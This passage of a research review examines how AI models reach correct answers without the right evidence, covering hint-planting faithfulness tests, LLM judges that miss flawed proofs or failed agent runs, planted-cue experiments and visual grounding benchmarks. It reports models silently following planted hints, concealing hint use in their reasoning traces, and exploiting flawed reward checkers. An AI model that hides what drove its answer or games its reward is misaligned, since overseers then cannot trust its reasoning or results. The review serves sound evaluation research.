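None of this shows that the model's answer depended on a supported step. A model might describe a photograph accurately and then give the same answer it would have given without the description. Researchers test for this by cutting the reasoning trace short, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it, and checking whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews these experiments, reports that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

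A different test plants a hint in the question and checks whether the trace acknowledges using it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which one of 12 models switched to a wrong answer that a hint had suggested. Because the answer changed to match the hint, the hint very probably influenced it. Young then used three automatic classifiers to check whether each trace acknowledged this influence. The first searched for set phrases and classified 74.4% of the traces as faithful. The second added a panel of language models for cases without a match and classified 82.6% as faithful. The third used a single language model to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, and classified 69.7% as faithful.

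The gap was widest for hints that invited sycophancy, such as a professor's suggested answer. The panel method classified 97.3% of those traces as faithful, while the single judge classified 53.9% as faithful. Only the panel method accepted the trace in 883 cases, and only the single judge did in 2. Apparently the models nearly always mentioned the professor, and the classifiers applied different standards for whether a mention was enough to make a trace faithful. The choice of classifier also affected the ranking of models, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by the other.

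A model can also mention a cue and still follow it. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked vision-language models about the colours of shapes and marked a wrong option in the image. On 50 questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly without marks, it chose the marked option 44 times, and 40 of those errors were silent, meaning that the model didn't mention any cue. Adding a written hint for the same wrong option raised the errors to 49 but reduced the silent ones to 6. Someone who counted only silent errors would have thought the model had improved. Of the 49 explanations, 35 mentioned the written hint but not the marks.

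Marks that pointed to the right option raised the model's score from 50 to 91 out of 100. Most of that gain presumably came from ungrounded correct answers, but an evaluator who didn't know about the marks would see only a very good result.

### Language models as judges

Long traces and agent runs are too numerous for people to read, so researchers increasingly have a language model check them. In mathematics, these judges' accuracy varies greatly with the task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 told correct proofs from broken ones 98% of the time in a simple equational system. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, accepted only 27 of the 103 correct proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) notes that earlier tests of step-checking mostly involve elementary reasoning, so good results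 on them may not carry over to harder material.

*LemmaBench* (2026) had experts review 44 proofs in research-level mathematics. Of the proofs that an AI judge had accepted, the experts accepted between 67% and 83%, depending on the model that wrote them. The rest were, in effect, ungrounded answers that the judge had missed. Requiring the judge to approve each step separately made it stricter, but it then rejected proofs over imprecisions that a person would ignore.

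In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which used real students' work, every judge badly misgraded at least 26% of the solutions. The researchers attributed 20 of the errors they categorised (31%) to excessive leniency about gaps in the logic. *QEDBENCH* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which human graders gave zero to a "proof" of a false statement in algebra because the statement was wrong, while AI judges rewarded the invented mathematics. Those judges would be least useful when a bad argument reaches the expected conclusion.

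Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because they can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 wrong verdicts that one judging model gave on a set of health questions. Three other judges repeated the error 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their mistakes were independent.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI judges with human labels on agent runs. The best judge found the first mistake in 26.8% of failed software-engineering runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. On much shorter scientific runs, the best score was 63.2%. None of the six judges is among the newest models, so current ones may do better.

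Deciding whether a computer-use run had failed at all looks much easier, partly because 541 of the 721 runs had failed. The judges' F1 scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of flags that are right, ranged from 82% to 88%, but a judge that flagged every run would have scored about 86%. GPT-5.5's score of 87% works out to catching 98% of the failures and wrongly flagging about 80% of the successful runs.

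### What detector errors do to a forecast

The effect of such errors is easy to work out for the two systems in the earlier example. Their true ungrounded shares were 41% for the cue-heavy system and about 10% for the cue-light one. Suppose a detector catches 80% of ungrounded correct answers (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 20% of grounded ones (its false-alarm rate). Then

measured share = 0.8 × true share + 0.2 × (1 − true share)

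The cue-heavy system appears to have an ungrounded share of 45% and the cue-light one 26%. The order is right, but the apparent difference is less than twofold when the true difference is fourfold. The detector's errors affect individual flags more. A flag is right 74% of the time in the cue-heavy system but only 32% of the time in the cue-light system, because the cue-light system has many more grounded answers that the detector can flag by mistake.

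Real judges can be much worse than this. The last two rows of the table use error rates calculated from Rahman, Kim and colleagues' results on 306 failed and 294 successful software-engineering runs. Those judges were looking for failed runs, not ungrounded correct answers, so the rows only illustrate how much the error rates matter.

| Detector | Sensitivity | False alarms | Measured share, cue-heavy / cue-light | Chance that a flag is right, cue-heavy / cue-light |
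|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 41% / 10% | 100% / 100% |
| Made-up example | 80% | 20% | 45% / 26% | 74% / 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 66% / 58% | 51% / 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 23% / 19% | 57% / 18% |

If someone knows a detector's error rates, they can undo the distortion in the measured shares:

true share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

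This correction requires a sample of answers whose grounding is known, and the detector's error rates must be the same for every system compared. If the hypothetical detector wrongly flagged 41% of the cue-light system's grounded answers and 20% of the cue-heavy system's, the two systems would look equally bad. The correction also can't identify which individual flags were wrong.

Imperfect flags can still be informative. If the cue becomes no better than chance, about 37% of the answers that the made-up detector flagged in the cue-heavy system would later be wrong, compared with about 7% of those it didn't flag.

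That calculation assumes that the detector's errors are random, and they may not be. An object detector tends to miss small or half-hidden objects, and so to mark true statements about them as unsupported. If the model is also more likely to get those pictures wrong after a shift, the flags will predict failure quite well, even if every flagged answer rested on the right evidence. To rule this out, a study has to compare flagged and unflagged answers on inputs of similar difficulty.

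## Experiments in which a misleading cue is planted

Researchers can avoid most of these detection problems by planting the cue themselves, because they then know which evidence is wrong. They take inputs with correct labels, add a feature that goes with one of the answers, and train a model on the result. An ordinary test leaves the cue in place, while a shifted test removes it or moves it to inputs with a different answer, where it conflicts with the valid evidence. They compare the results with those of a second model trained without the cue.

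Two older experiments made this design familiar. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built a data set called Waterbirds by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Standard classifiers do well on average but much worse on waterbirds over land. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

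### A patch on pictures of cars

In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for 30 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and saved a copy of the classifier. They then continued training with a 4-by-4-pixel patch added to the lower right corner of the car pictures, keeping all the labels correct. They ran the experiment five times with different random seeds.

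To measure reliance on the patch, the researchers added it to 9,000 test pictures of things other than cars and counted how often the predicted class changed. The patch-trained classifiers changed their prediction for 33.5% of the pictures, and the clean copies for 1.2%. These figures include changes to classes other than "car" and changes from predictions that were already wrong. But the two versions of each picture differed only in the patch, so the patch must have caused the changes.

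The patch-trained classifiers also did badly when the cue was removed, recognising only 48.3% of cars without a patch. In a related set of runs, classifiers recognised about 90% of cars before training included the patch, 78% after 10 epochs with it, and about 60% after 20 or more, though the results varied a lot between seeds. Since these classifiers could already recognise cars, they lost that ability or stopped using it.

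The test of reliance used pictures of things other than cars, while the failures were on cars, so the two results are separate observations. But the experiment compares only two kinds of classifier. Zhang, Ren and colleagues did not test whether the more sensitive of two patch-trained classifiers misses more cars, which someone choosing between them would want to know.

The 33.5% figure does not measure how severe such failures usually are, because the researchers chose the patch to have a large effect. In preliminary runs, three patch strengths raised sensitivity by 12.7, 32.7 and 41.8 percentage points, and the researchers required a rise of at least 30 points when choosing among them.

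They then tried to undo the reliance on the patch with a small number of extra pictures. In the counterexample update, about half of these pictures showed things other than cars with the patch, correctly labeled, and the rest showed cars without it. The matched update used the same pictures and labels without the patches. Both updates also included thousands of replayed training pictures.

| Extra pictures | Fall in sensitivity, counterexamples | Fall in sensitivity, matched update |
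|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.7 points | 8.8 points |
| 50 | 23.4 points | 8.7 points |
| 200 | 27.7 points | 7.8 points |

With 50 counterexamples, sensitivity fell to about 10%, and the share of cars recognised rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. More counterexamples helped further, but more matched pictures did not. The matched update probably helped a little because it contained cars without patches, which also weaken the link. Even 200 counterexamples left sensitivity at about 6%, well above the clean copies' 1.2%.

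Zhang, Ren and colleagues also planted an association in real chest X-rays, by selecting images instead of altering them. In the training images, every patient with an enlarged heart had been X-rayed from front to back, and every healthy patient from back to front. The classifier scored 98.2% on test images with the same pairing and 39.6% on images with the pairing reversed. A classifier that used only the direction of the X-ray would have scored 0% on the reversed images, so this one must have used something else as well. The heart looks larger in front-to-back X-rays, which makes the reversed cases harder to diagnose and may explain part of the drop.

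### Hints and flawed checkers

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, planted cues for language models that solve mathematics and coding problems. In one setting, they added an open hint that attributed the correct answer to a Stanford professor. In another, the hint was hidden. In mathematics, the question's index number matched the correct answer, and the researchers trained models on such questions, rewarding correct answers, until the models exploited the pattern. In a third setting, they left the questions unchanged and trained with a flawed checker that also rewarded any number divisible by 5 in mathematics, or any solution containing a "2" in coding.

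They expected a model that takes its answer from a hint to settle on that answer before working through the problem. To test this, they interrupted the reasoning trace after each step, made the model start its answer, and measured how concentrated its probabilities were on a few possible continuations. A model already committed early in the trace got a high score. Computing the score doesn't require the correct answer.

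The table gives the AUC, the chance that the score ranks a random shortcut answer above a random faithful one, across three small models.

| Cue | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Open hint | 0.78–0.83 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Hidden hint | 0.86–0.94 | 0.69–0.77 |
| Flawed checker | 0.90–0.95 | 0.70–0.77 |

In mathematics, early confidence worked better than having GPT-4o read the traces, with F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.95 compared with 0.59 to 0.66. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that coding is harder because its answers are longer, so it is hard to tell from the start of an answer whether the model has settled on all of it.

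However, in the two hint settings they call an answer a shortcut only if it is right with the hint and wrong without it. Every shortcut therefore fails by definition when the hint is removed, so the experiment doesn't test whether answers based on a hint go on to fail. For example, a model might copy the professor's answer to a problem it could also have solved. That answer is ungrounded, but if the model still answers correctly without the hint, the copied answer doesn't count as a shortcut. Predicting failure from ungrounded answers requires knowing how common these cases are, but the definition excludes them.

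The early-confidence score isn't circular in the same way, because the researchers can compute it while the hint is still there. It seems to be a reasonable way to find answers that will fail once that particular hint is removed. But the labels contain some noise, because the researchers kept only challenging mathematics problems, and a model that solves a problem half the time has a 25% chance of getting it right on one attempt and wrong on the next, even if it ignores the hint.

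The experiments with a flawed checker have a more basic problem, because the answers they count as "shortcuts" are wrong. The researchers identify them by marking the same answers again with a correct checker. In one example, a model correctly works out that a sum has two parts, 1 and 15, but then answers 15, which is divisible by 5, instead of 16. These cases may be informative about training with bad rewards, but they aren't ungrounded correct answers.

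In a more relevant hidden-hint example, the task is to find how many pupils in a class take only mathematics, and the answer is 39. Without the hint, the trained model derives 39 and repeats it several times, but then switches to 28 because that would fit better with the options "typically provided in such problems", although the question has no options. So a model that has learned to rely on a cue can fail even when its own working reaches the right answer.

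### Arithmetic and letter puzzles

Some researchers train small language models from scratch on artificial tasks, which lets them control everything the model sees. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, used arithmetic with one written intermediate step. To work out (a − b) × c, the model writes d × c, where d = a − b, and then writes the answer. The numbers run from 0 to 37 and then start again at 0.

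The cue is the value of c. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is, and if c is 19, the answer is always 0 or 19. Wang and colleagues compared problems in which c was 0, 2 or 19 with problems in general. When c had one of these values, the models more often reached the right answer after a wrong intermediate step, and changing the step had less effect on their predictions. The researchers concluded that the models were skipping the step and using the shortcut.

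This doesn't necessarily follow, because a model that faithfully multiplied whatever step it was given would still answer 0 when c is 0. Averaged over the three special values of c, a random change to d leaves the correct product the same about 52% of the time, compared with about 8% over all values of c. So even a faithful model would look as if it relied on the shortcut. "Anything times 0 is 0" is also a good reason for answering 0. The experiment never breaks the link between c and the answer, so it doesn't measure later failure.

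Another of their experiments shows why an unfaithful trace is not always a warning sign. They corrupted 10% of the intermediate steps in the training data but only 1% of the questions. The models first learned to use the intermediate step and got about 90% of the answers right. Later they learned to calculate the answer directly from the question and got about 99% right. By then their answers no longer came from the intermediate step but still depended on the question, which is the right evidence.

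Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, changed a regularity of the task instead of adding a cue. Their test environment, DataAlchemy, uses four-letter strings and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the last letter to the front. They trained very small models on some combinations of these operations and tested them on others.

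Models trained to do the operations in one order got every final answer right when told to use the opposite order, but all their intermediate steps were wrong. For example, given AAAB and told to replace the letters and then move them, a model should write NNNO and then ONNN. Instead, it used the order from training and wrote BAAA and then ONNN. The final answer was still correct because the order doesn't affect the result.

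These are clear examples of right answers with wrong working, and the habit behind them also fails elsewhere. A model trained on one order gave no fully correct responses when it had to do the replacement twice. But the wrong working appeared only on a shifted test. On the ordinary tests that Zhao and colleagues report, all the steps and answers were correct, so inspecting the working there would have given no warning.

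Correct intermediate steps did not guarantee a correct answer either. The researchers trained models on every combination except replacing the letters twice, then tested them on that combination. All the intermediate steps were right, but only 0.01% of the answers were. In training, a move had always followed an initial replacement, so the models moved the letters when they should have replaced them again.

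The other shifts changed the length and format of the questions. Models trained on four-letter strings got 100% of four-letter problems right and 0% of those with two, three, five or six letters. Inserting random symbols into the questions also hurt performance a lot, mostly when the symbols disturbed the letters or the names of the operations. Neither result requires a misleading cue. A model may use the right letters but never have learned what to do with a fifth. Zhao and colleagues think their conclusions extend to large language models, but results from four-layer networks trained only on letter strings are weak evidence for that.

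### How much depends on the choice of cue

The patch on the cars was a perfectly reliable cue, since only cars had it. Cues outside the laboratory are usually less reliable, which makes a large difference. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid a texture over each CIFAR-10 photograph, with one texture for each class, and varied how often the texture matched the object's class. They then trained simple classifiers on seven fixed image representations, most taken from existing networks. The table shows average accuracy.

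| Texture matches object in training | Test: matching texture | Test: texture removed | Test: conflicting texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9% | 65.9% | 56.9% |
| 25% | 72.0% | 66.1% | 55.2% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 65.7% | 50.8% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 62.7% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 35.6% | 11.4% |

At 75% reliability, removing the texture lowers accuracy from 91.3% to 62.7%. Classifiers trained with a useless texture score 65.9% on the same pictures, so only about 3 points of the drop are damage from having relied on the texture. The rest is the loss of a helpful cue. At 100% reliability, the damage is about 30 points. This difference fits LaBonte and Muthukumar's result that exceptions in the training data keep a network learning the intended feature.

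Models also relied more on stronger textures. When the texture was perfectly reliable, accuracy on conflicting pictures was 28.2% with the faintest texture and 7.8% with the strongest. Further training could also change reliance quickly. Park and colleagues trained whole networks with a texture that matched the label only at chance, and these scored 30.5% on conflicting pictures. After one more epoch of training with a highly predictive texture, they scored 4.7%. A measurement of reliance made before a model's last round of training may therefore be out of date.

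Bacha and George saw a similar gradual effect with a patch on pictures of dogs. As they patched a larger share of the training pictures, accuracy fell both on dogs without the patch and on ships with it.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, found something more like a threshold. They trained an agent on factual questions, where web search helps, and mathematics problems, where it doesn't. They attached a cue to the factual questions, and later put the same cue on mathematics problems. One cue was an instruction about how to format the answer. When at least 80% of its appearances in training were on questions that called for a search, this cue raised the rate of needless searches on school-level mathematics problems by 8 to 10 percentage points. At 70% or below, it had almost no effect. They trained only one agent for each setting, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

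The agent's reliance on a cue was also a poor predictor of how many answers it got wrong. A tag that looked like a web-index reference raised needless searches from 0.9% to 40.1%, but accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, presumably because the agent could ignore what it found. The formatting instruction raised needless searches by 9.5 points, but accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%. Some planted cues had little effect. For example, tags suggesting computer code, attached to the mathematics problems in training, caused few needless uses of the coding tool on factual questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because the agent never got much better at the mathematics.

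Planting a cue is a good way to establish cause. Classifiers trained with the patch fail on cars without it, and classifiers that never saw the patch don't, so reliance on the patch is almost certainly the cause. The design can't show how often models rely on natural cues or how much harm this does, because the experimenter decides how visible the cue is, how reliable it is in training, and how completely it stops predicting the label afterwards. To answer those questions, researchers have to study unaltered models and data.

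## Questions about images: which correct answers are lost after a shift

Visual question answering suits this kind of study because some of its data sets record which objects a question is about. GQA, a large collection of questions about photographs, does this for most of its questions. Researchers can therefore check whether an ordinary model's answers depend on the right objects without planting a cue or giving the model special training.

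### Removing the objects a question is about

Reich and colleagues run a model three times on the same question. They give it every object detected in the picture, then only the relevant objects, then only the irrelevant ones. They call their measure Faithful & Plausible Visual Grounding (FPVG), and it counts an answer as grounded if

answer(all) = answer(relevant only) and answer(all) ≠ answer(irrelevant only)

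Suppose a picture shows a banana, a cup and a newspaper, and the question asks for the colour of the banana. A model that answers "yellow" has to answer "yellow" again when it gets only the banana, and something else when it gets only the cup and the newspaper. Whether "yellow" is correct makes no difference to the measure. The four possible results are:

| Relevant objects only | Irrelevant objects only | Verdict | Likely reason |
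|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | Different answer | Grounded | The answer came from the banana |
| Same answer | Same answer | Ungrounded | The model would say "yellow" anyway |
| Different answer | Same answer | Ungrounded | The answer came from the cup or the newspaper |
| Different answer | Different answer | Ungrounded | The model needed both, or its answer is unstable |

The models in this study take a list of detected objects as input instead of pixels, so removing an object shortens the list rather than leaving a hole in the image. The shorter lists don't seem to have confused the models much. With only the relevant objects, one model lost about 4 points of accuracy, but the others lost about a point at most, and several gained. With only the irrelevant objects, and so without the evidence, the models still answered between 36% and 50% of the questions correctly. Some of those answers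 were lucky guesses, since GQA includes yes-or-no questions. Only 23% to 36% of answers counted as grounded.

The true figure may be higher, because the measure can wrongly flag grounded answers. Reich and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of a football player's jersey, where the annotation marks one player but the picture shows several in the same colours. If the researchers remove only the marked player, the model can still use a teammate's jersey to give the same answer.

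Redundant evidence, a problem for every removal test, causes a similar error. A model might use the banana's color when it is visible and answer "yellow" when it isn't. If the banana is yellow, the model gives the same answer all three times and the measure counts that answer as ungrounded, although the same model would pass with a green banana. The measure will therefore tend to overcount ungrounded answers on ordinary tests, where the model's default answer usually matches the image.

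### When the common answers change

Reich and colleagues then used GQA-101k, a version of GQA in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between the training data and the test. For example, if most bananas in training are yellow, the test might contain more green ones. A model can then no longer rely on the usual answers from training, but the pictures are as readable as before.

They report the ratio of correct to incorrect answers, r, which converts to an accuracy of r/(1 + r). The table shows this accuracy for four models. Each figure is the median of five training runs, except for VLR, which needed only one.

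| Model | Grounded, ordinary test | Grounded, shifted test | Ungrounded, ordinary test | Ungrounded, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 57% | 44% | 53% | 30% |
| MAC | 59% | 44% | 54% | 31% |
| MMN | 66% | 55% | 53% | 36% |
| VLR | 66% | 68% | 52% | 51% |

UpDn, a 2018 model that weights objects by attention, is typical. On the ordinary test, its ungrounded answers were right almost as often as its grounded ones. After the shift, it lost about a quarter of its accuracy on grounded questions and more than two fifths on ungrounded ones. Two versions of UpDn trained to attend to the right regions lost about as much accuracy on ungrounded questions as the original did.

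This appears to support the claim about kinds of input, since questions that a model answers without using the relevant objects are more often answered wrongly once the usual answers change. But accuracy also fell a lot on the grounded questions. An answer can depend on the banana and still be biased towards "yellow", so passing the three-run test gives only partial protection.

VLR is the exception. It is a symbolic system, which follows explicit rules to look up an answer in the object detector's output. The other models choose from answers they learned in training, so they can pick up which answers are common, but this barely affects VLR. More than 60% of VLR's answers were ungrounded by the three-run measure. These were less accurate than its grounded answers on both tests, but they didn't get noticeably worse after the shift. An ungrounded answer is at risk only if the shift makes what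 it relies on less reliable, and whatever VLR used instead of the relevant objects was about as reliable after the shift as before (c′ ≈ c in the earlier formula).

Bad object detection could also explain part of the pattern in the other models. If the detector describes a banana poorly, the model may have to guess the usual colour, which is usually right on the ordinary test but usually wrong on the shifted one. Reich and Schultz cite their own earlier work in which noisy visual input affected shifted tests in particular. A flag for ungrounded answers would still be useful in that case, but the remedy would be a better detector.

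A change in the usual answers is also a narrow shift. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) trained two models on one data set at a time and tested them on others, where the pictures, the wording and the answers all differ. Accuracy always fell, by at least 5.3 percentage points, and it fell most on VizWiz, a set of questions that visually impaired people asked about their own photographs.

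They didn't measure grounding, and some of the loss had nothing to do with where the models looked. A model that picks from a fixed list of answers taken from the Visual Genome data set could get at most 32.3% on VizWiz, because the other correct answers aren't on its list. People who checked the automatic marking also found that it rejected correct answers, especially on shifted tests. Measuring the effect of grounding under a realistic shift requires separating it from problems like these.

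### Shifted tests that ungrounded answers can pass

Reich and Schultz start from what a shifted test ought to do. Their framework, Visually Grounded Reasoning, has one rule:

correct answer → right evidence and sound reasoning

An ideal shifted test should therefore leave no ungrounded correct answers, and accuracy on it should equal the percentage of questions with grounded correct answers. Accuracy also shouldn't exceed the percentage of all answers, right or wrong, that are grounded.

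None of the four shifted tests they examined came close. The figures below are percentages of all questions for UpDn on GQA-CP-large, a bigger test built on the same principle as GQA-101k.

| | Ordinary test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded, correct | 18.7% | 14.9% |
| Ungrounded, correct | 45.9% | 29.7% |
| Grounded, wrong | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Ungrounded, wrong | 29.8% | 46.9% |

After the shift, the ungrounded share of correct answers fell only from 71% to 67%. For LXMERT, a slightly newer and more accurate model, it fell from 71% to 68%. Results were similar on GQA-OOD, whose shifted test consists of questions with unusual answers.

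Ungrounded correct answers fell by 35%, compared with 20% for grounded ones. These figures show an association, not a forecast, and we can't tell which answers were lost because the two tests contain different questions. For a rough estimate of how useful the difference would be in forecasting failures, we can assume that the questions were the same, that each answer kept its grounding label, and that no wrong answers became right. On those assumptions, 81% of the lost answers had been ungrounded, only 10 percentage points more than the 71% of all correct answers that were ungrounded to begin with.

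The same assumptions give an AUC of about 0.57 for UpDn, where 0.5 is guessing, and between 0.53 and 0.59 for the other models and data sets with both kinds of test. The perfect detector from the earlier arithmetic would score 0.87 on the cue-heavy system when the cue becomes random. Part of the gap probably comes from errors in the three-run measure, and part from the shift itself, which also hurt grounded answers. These numbers are too crude to be conclusive, but they make it doubtful that this flag alone could separate safe answers from unsafe ones.

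In VQA-HAT-CP, the smallest of the data sets, using different questions before and after the shift strongly affects the comparison. The number of ungrounded correct answers fell by 27%, and the number of grounded ones by only 8%. But accuracy *within* the ungrounded group fell from 61% to 46%, and within the grounded group from 56% to 45%, which are much more similar losses. Both calculations are right, but they differ because the percentage of questions that counted as grounded rose from 23% to 27% between the two tests, which partly offset the fall in grounded correct answers. Testing the same questions before and after the shift would avoid this ambiguity.

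Reich and Schultz came closer to doing that with a test of their own, GQA-AUG. They took questions whose answer is the name of an object, such as a cat, and kept the wording. Then they edited the description of the object so that "dog", "bird" or another animal became correct, with up to ten new answers for each question. UpDn's accuracy fell from 40% on the original questions to 16% on the edited ones. For the five models they tested without special training, ungrounded correct answers made up only 4% to 6% of the edited questions. (VLR improved from 39% to 81%, probably because the edited descriptions were cleaner than what the detector had supplied.)

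That is much nearer to their ideal, but largely because of how they built the test. A model that ignores the animal gives the same answer to every version of a question, and that answer can be correct for at most one version. So the low figure confirms that models score badly on this test if they don't look, but it doesn't show that they will do as badly after release. In many places bananas will still be yellow, so a model can get their color right without looking, and the four older tests suggest that ungrounded answers can remain useful through quite large changes.

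Each edited version in GQA-AUG has an original, so one could also label the correct answers to the originals as grounded or ungrounded and check which group fails more often on the edited versions. This would test the claim about single examples as well as the one about kinds of input. Reich and Schultz's main results give totals for each test and do not include this comparison.

### Current models

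UpDn and LXMERT are older systems. Current vision-language models learn from far more data, take whole images as input and write free-form answers. Several studies from 2026 examine what these models base their answers on. Some count ungrounded correct answers and others change the evidence, but none of their main results show whether ungrounded correct answers fail more often than grounded ones after a change.

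The most direct count comes from Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*. They wrote 300 questions about images split into layers, one for the background and one for each object, and showed models the layers one at a time over a conversation. If a model answered correctly before seeing the layers it needed, they counted the answer as ungrounded. Between just under 30% and 39% of correct answers were ungrounded. (The figure depends on the order of the layers, and the paper's text and tables don't quite agree.) When the models had the full question from the start and the layers arrived one by one, the figure was 60% for the smallest model and 27% for Gemini-3.7-Flash, the most accurate.

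Timing can establish that a guess came before the evidence, but it can also count too many answers as guesses. Teja and colleagues grade the last answer in the conversation, and a model may guess "yellow", see the banana two turns later and keep its answer because it has now checked. Timing can also miss guesses, since a model that answers after the banana arrives may still be answering from habit.

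They also showed models the whole picture together with all the layers and asked which layers supported the answer. The eleven open models answered 59% of the questions correctly on average, but got both the answer and the exact set of layers right only 9% of the time. This standard is harsh, since citing one extra layer counts as a failure. Still, we can calculate from their averages that the models cited exactly the right layers for about 15% of their correct answers and about 12% of their wrong ones. For these models, a correct citation is very weak evidence that the answer is correct, even before any shift.

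Another of their results complicates the three-run test. When they gave models only the layers a person would need to answer the question, average accuracy for the open models fell from 60% to 46%. The drop was largest for questions about relations between objects, at 23 points, compared with 8 points for questions about a single object. So the rest of the scene seems to help current models interpret the relevant part. The three-run test would count an answer as ungrounded if it changed for this reason, even though using the rest of the scene may be sensible.

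Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested models with some or all of the picture removed. Their main test was POPE, which asks whether a given object is present in a photograph. Randomly deleting 75% of the image tokens, the pieces into which a model divides a picture, lowered the accuracy of two models by only about 3 points. The tokens had already exchanged information by then, so the remaining ones may have kept some information from the deleted ones. Blacking out 75% of the picture itself had a larger effect, but accuracy only fell from 94–98% to 76–81%. With no picture at all, most models dropped to 50%, which is chance. The models do use the picture, but they often need only a rough impression of it.

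Lan and colleagues then took photographs that did contain the object and replaced it with something unrelated. The correct answer changed from "yes" to "no", but six models still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time. Unlike the older shifted tests, this one compares answers to the same questions before and after the evidence changes. But nobody had first labelled the original answers as grounded or ungrounded. As with Zhu and colleagues' edited pictures, the repeated "yes" can't be both the evidence that the original answer was ungrounded and the later failure that this evidence is meant to predict.

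Another of their edits, which blacked out only the object's pixels, gave little separate warning of how a model would answer when the object was swapped. Across the six models, the rank correlation between the "yes" rates on the two edits is only about 0.09. Qwen3-VL-8B said "yes" to 94% of the blacked-out pictures, the highest rate, so a removal test would have marked it as the model that depended least on the object. When the object was swapped, it said "yes" only 34% of the time, the second-lowest rate. Six models are too few to prove much, and "yes" is a reasonable guess when the black patch is shaped like a baseball glove. But the result fits the earlier point that removing evidence doesn't reveal what a model will do when the evidence contradicts its expectations.

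### Safe decisions without adequate evidence

The same problem arises when a model has to decide whether to help. Suppose someone asks whether it is fine to mix the contents of two bottles, and the photograph shows bleach and ammonia. A model that warns against it may have read the labels, or it may warn whenever somebody mentions mixing cleaning products. Outcome-only evaluation counts the warning as correct in both cases.

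In *EviSafe*, Li and Liu (2026) tested eleven models on 1,181 scenarios that combine a picture with a request. They recorded how each model responded to the user, then asked it separately to report the evidence, the source of the risk and the right policy. A language model compared the response and the report with reference answers. Across 12,459 results, 29.8% were correct decisions with incomplete or wrong evidence, and only 9.8% were correct decisions with adequate evidence. About three quarters of the correct decisions therefore lacked adequate evidence by this standard.

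That standard concerns what a model can report, which isn't necessarily what it used. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that models can report the right evidence and then answer without using it. They asked questions such as "What color is the car?" about pictures with several possible objects, where a good answer would list the options or ask which one was meant. Even when told to list the candidates first, GPT-5.4-mini settled on a single answer 55% of the time on one data set. Models often did this after naming several candidates themselves. Adequate evidence in a report therefore doesn't guarantee that the decision will change when the evidence does.

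EviSafe includes a way to check this. Li and Liu wrote 2,452 variants of the scenarios, many of which remove only the danger. In the example with the bottles, water might replace the ammonia. A model that had read the labels should then stop warning, while one that reacts to the word "mix" should continue. This is very close to the experiment needed, because the ungrounded decisions are labelled in advance and the variants belong to the same scenarios. However, the main results give only aggregate scores for each model on the variants and don't separate the decisions that had adequate evidence from those that didn't.

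The scores for whole models don't show clearly whether better evidence goes with better adaptation. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best evidence score, 75.1 out of 100, and LLaVA-OneVision had the worst, 21.4. When a variant removed a danger that the model had recognised, Claude switched to treating the request as safe 74.9% of the time, and LLaVA-OneVision did so 96.6% of the time. However, LLaVA-OneVision had recognised only 31.5% of the dangers, compared with 77.9% for Claude. A model that treats most requests as safe will usually respond correctly once a request really is safe, even if it hasn't detected the change. Using these variants to test grounding would therefore require comparing decisions within the same model.

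### Consistency without a check on the evidence

In the newest of these studies, *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often very capable models fail on small variations of easy questions. They collected 544 prompts that people find simple, in families of four closely related versions. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try, but on average they got all four versions right in only 85.8% of families. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

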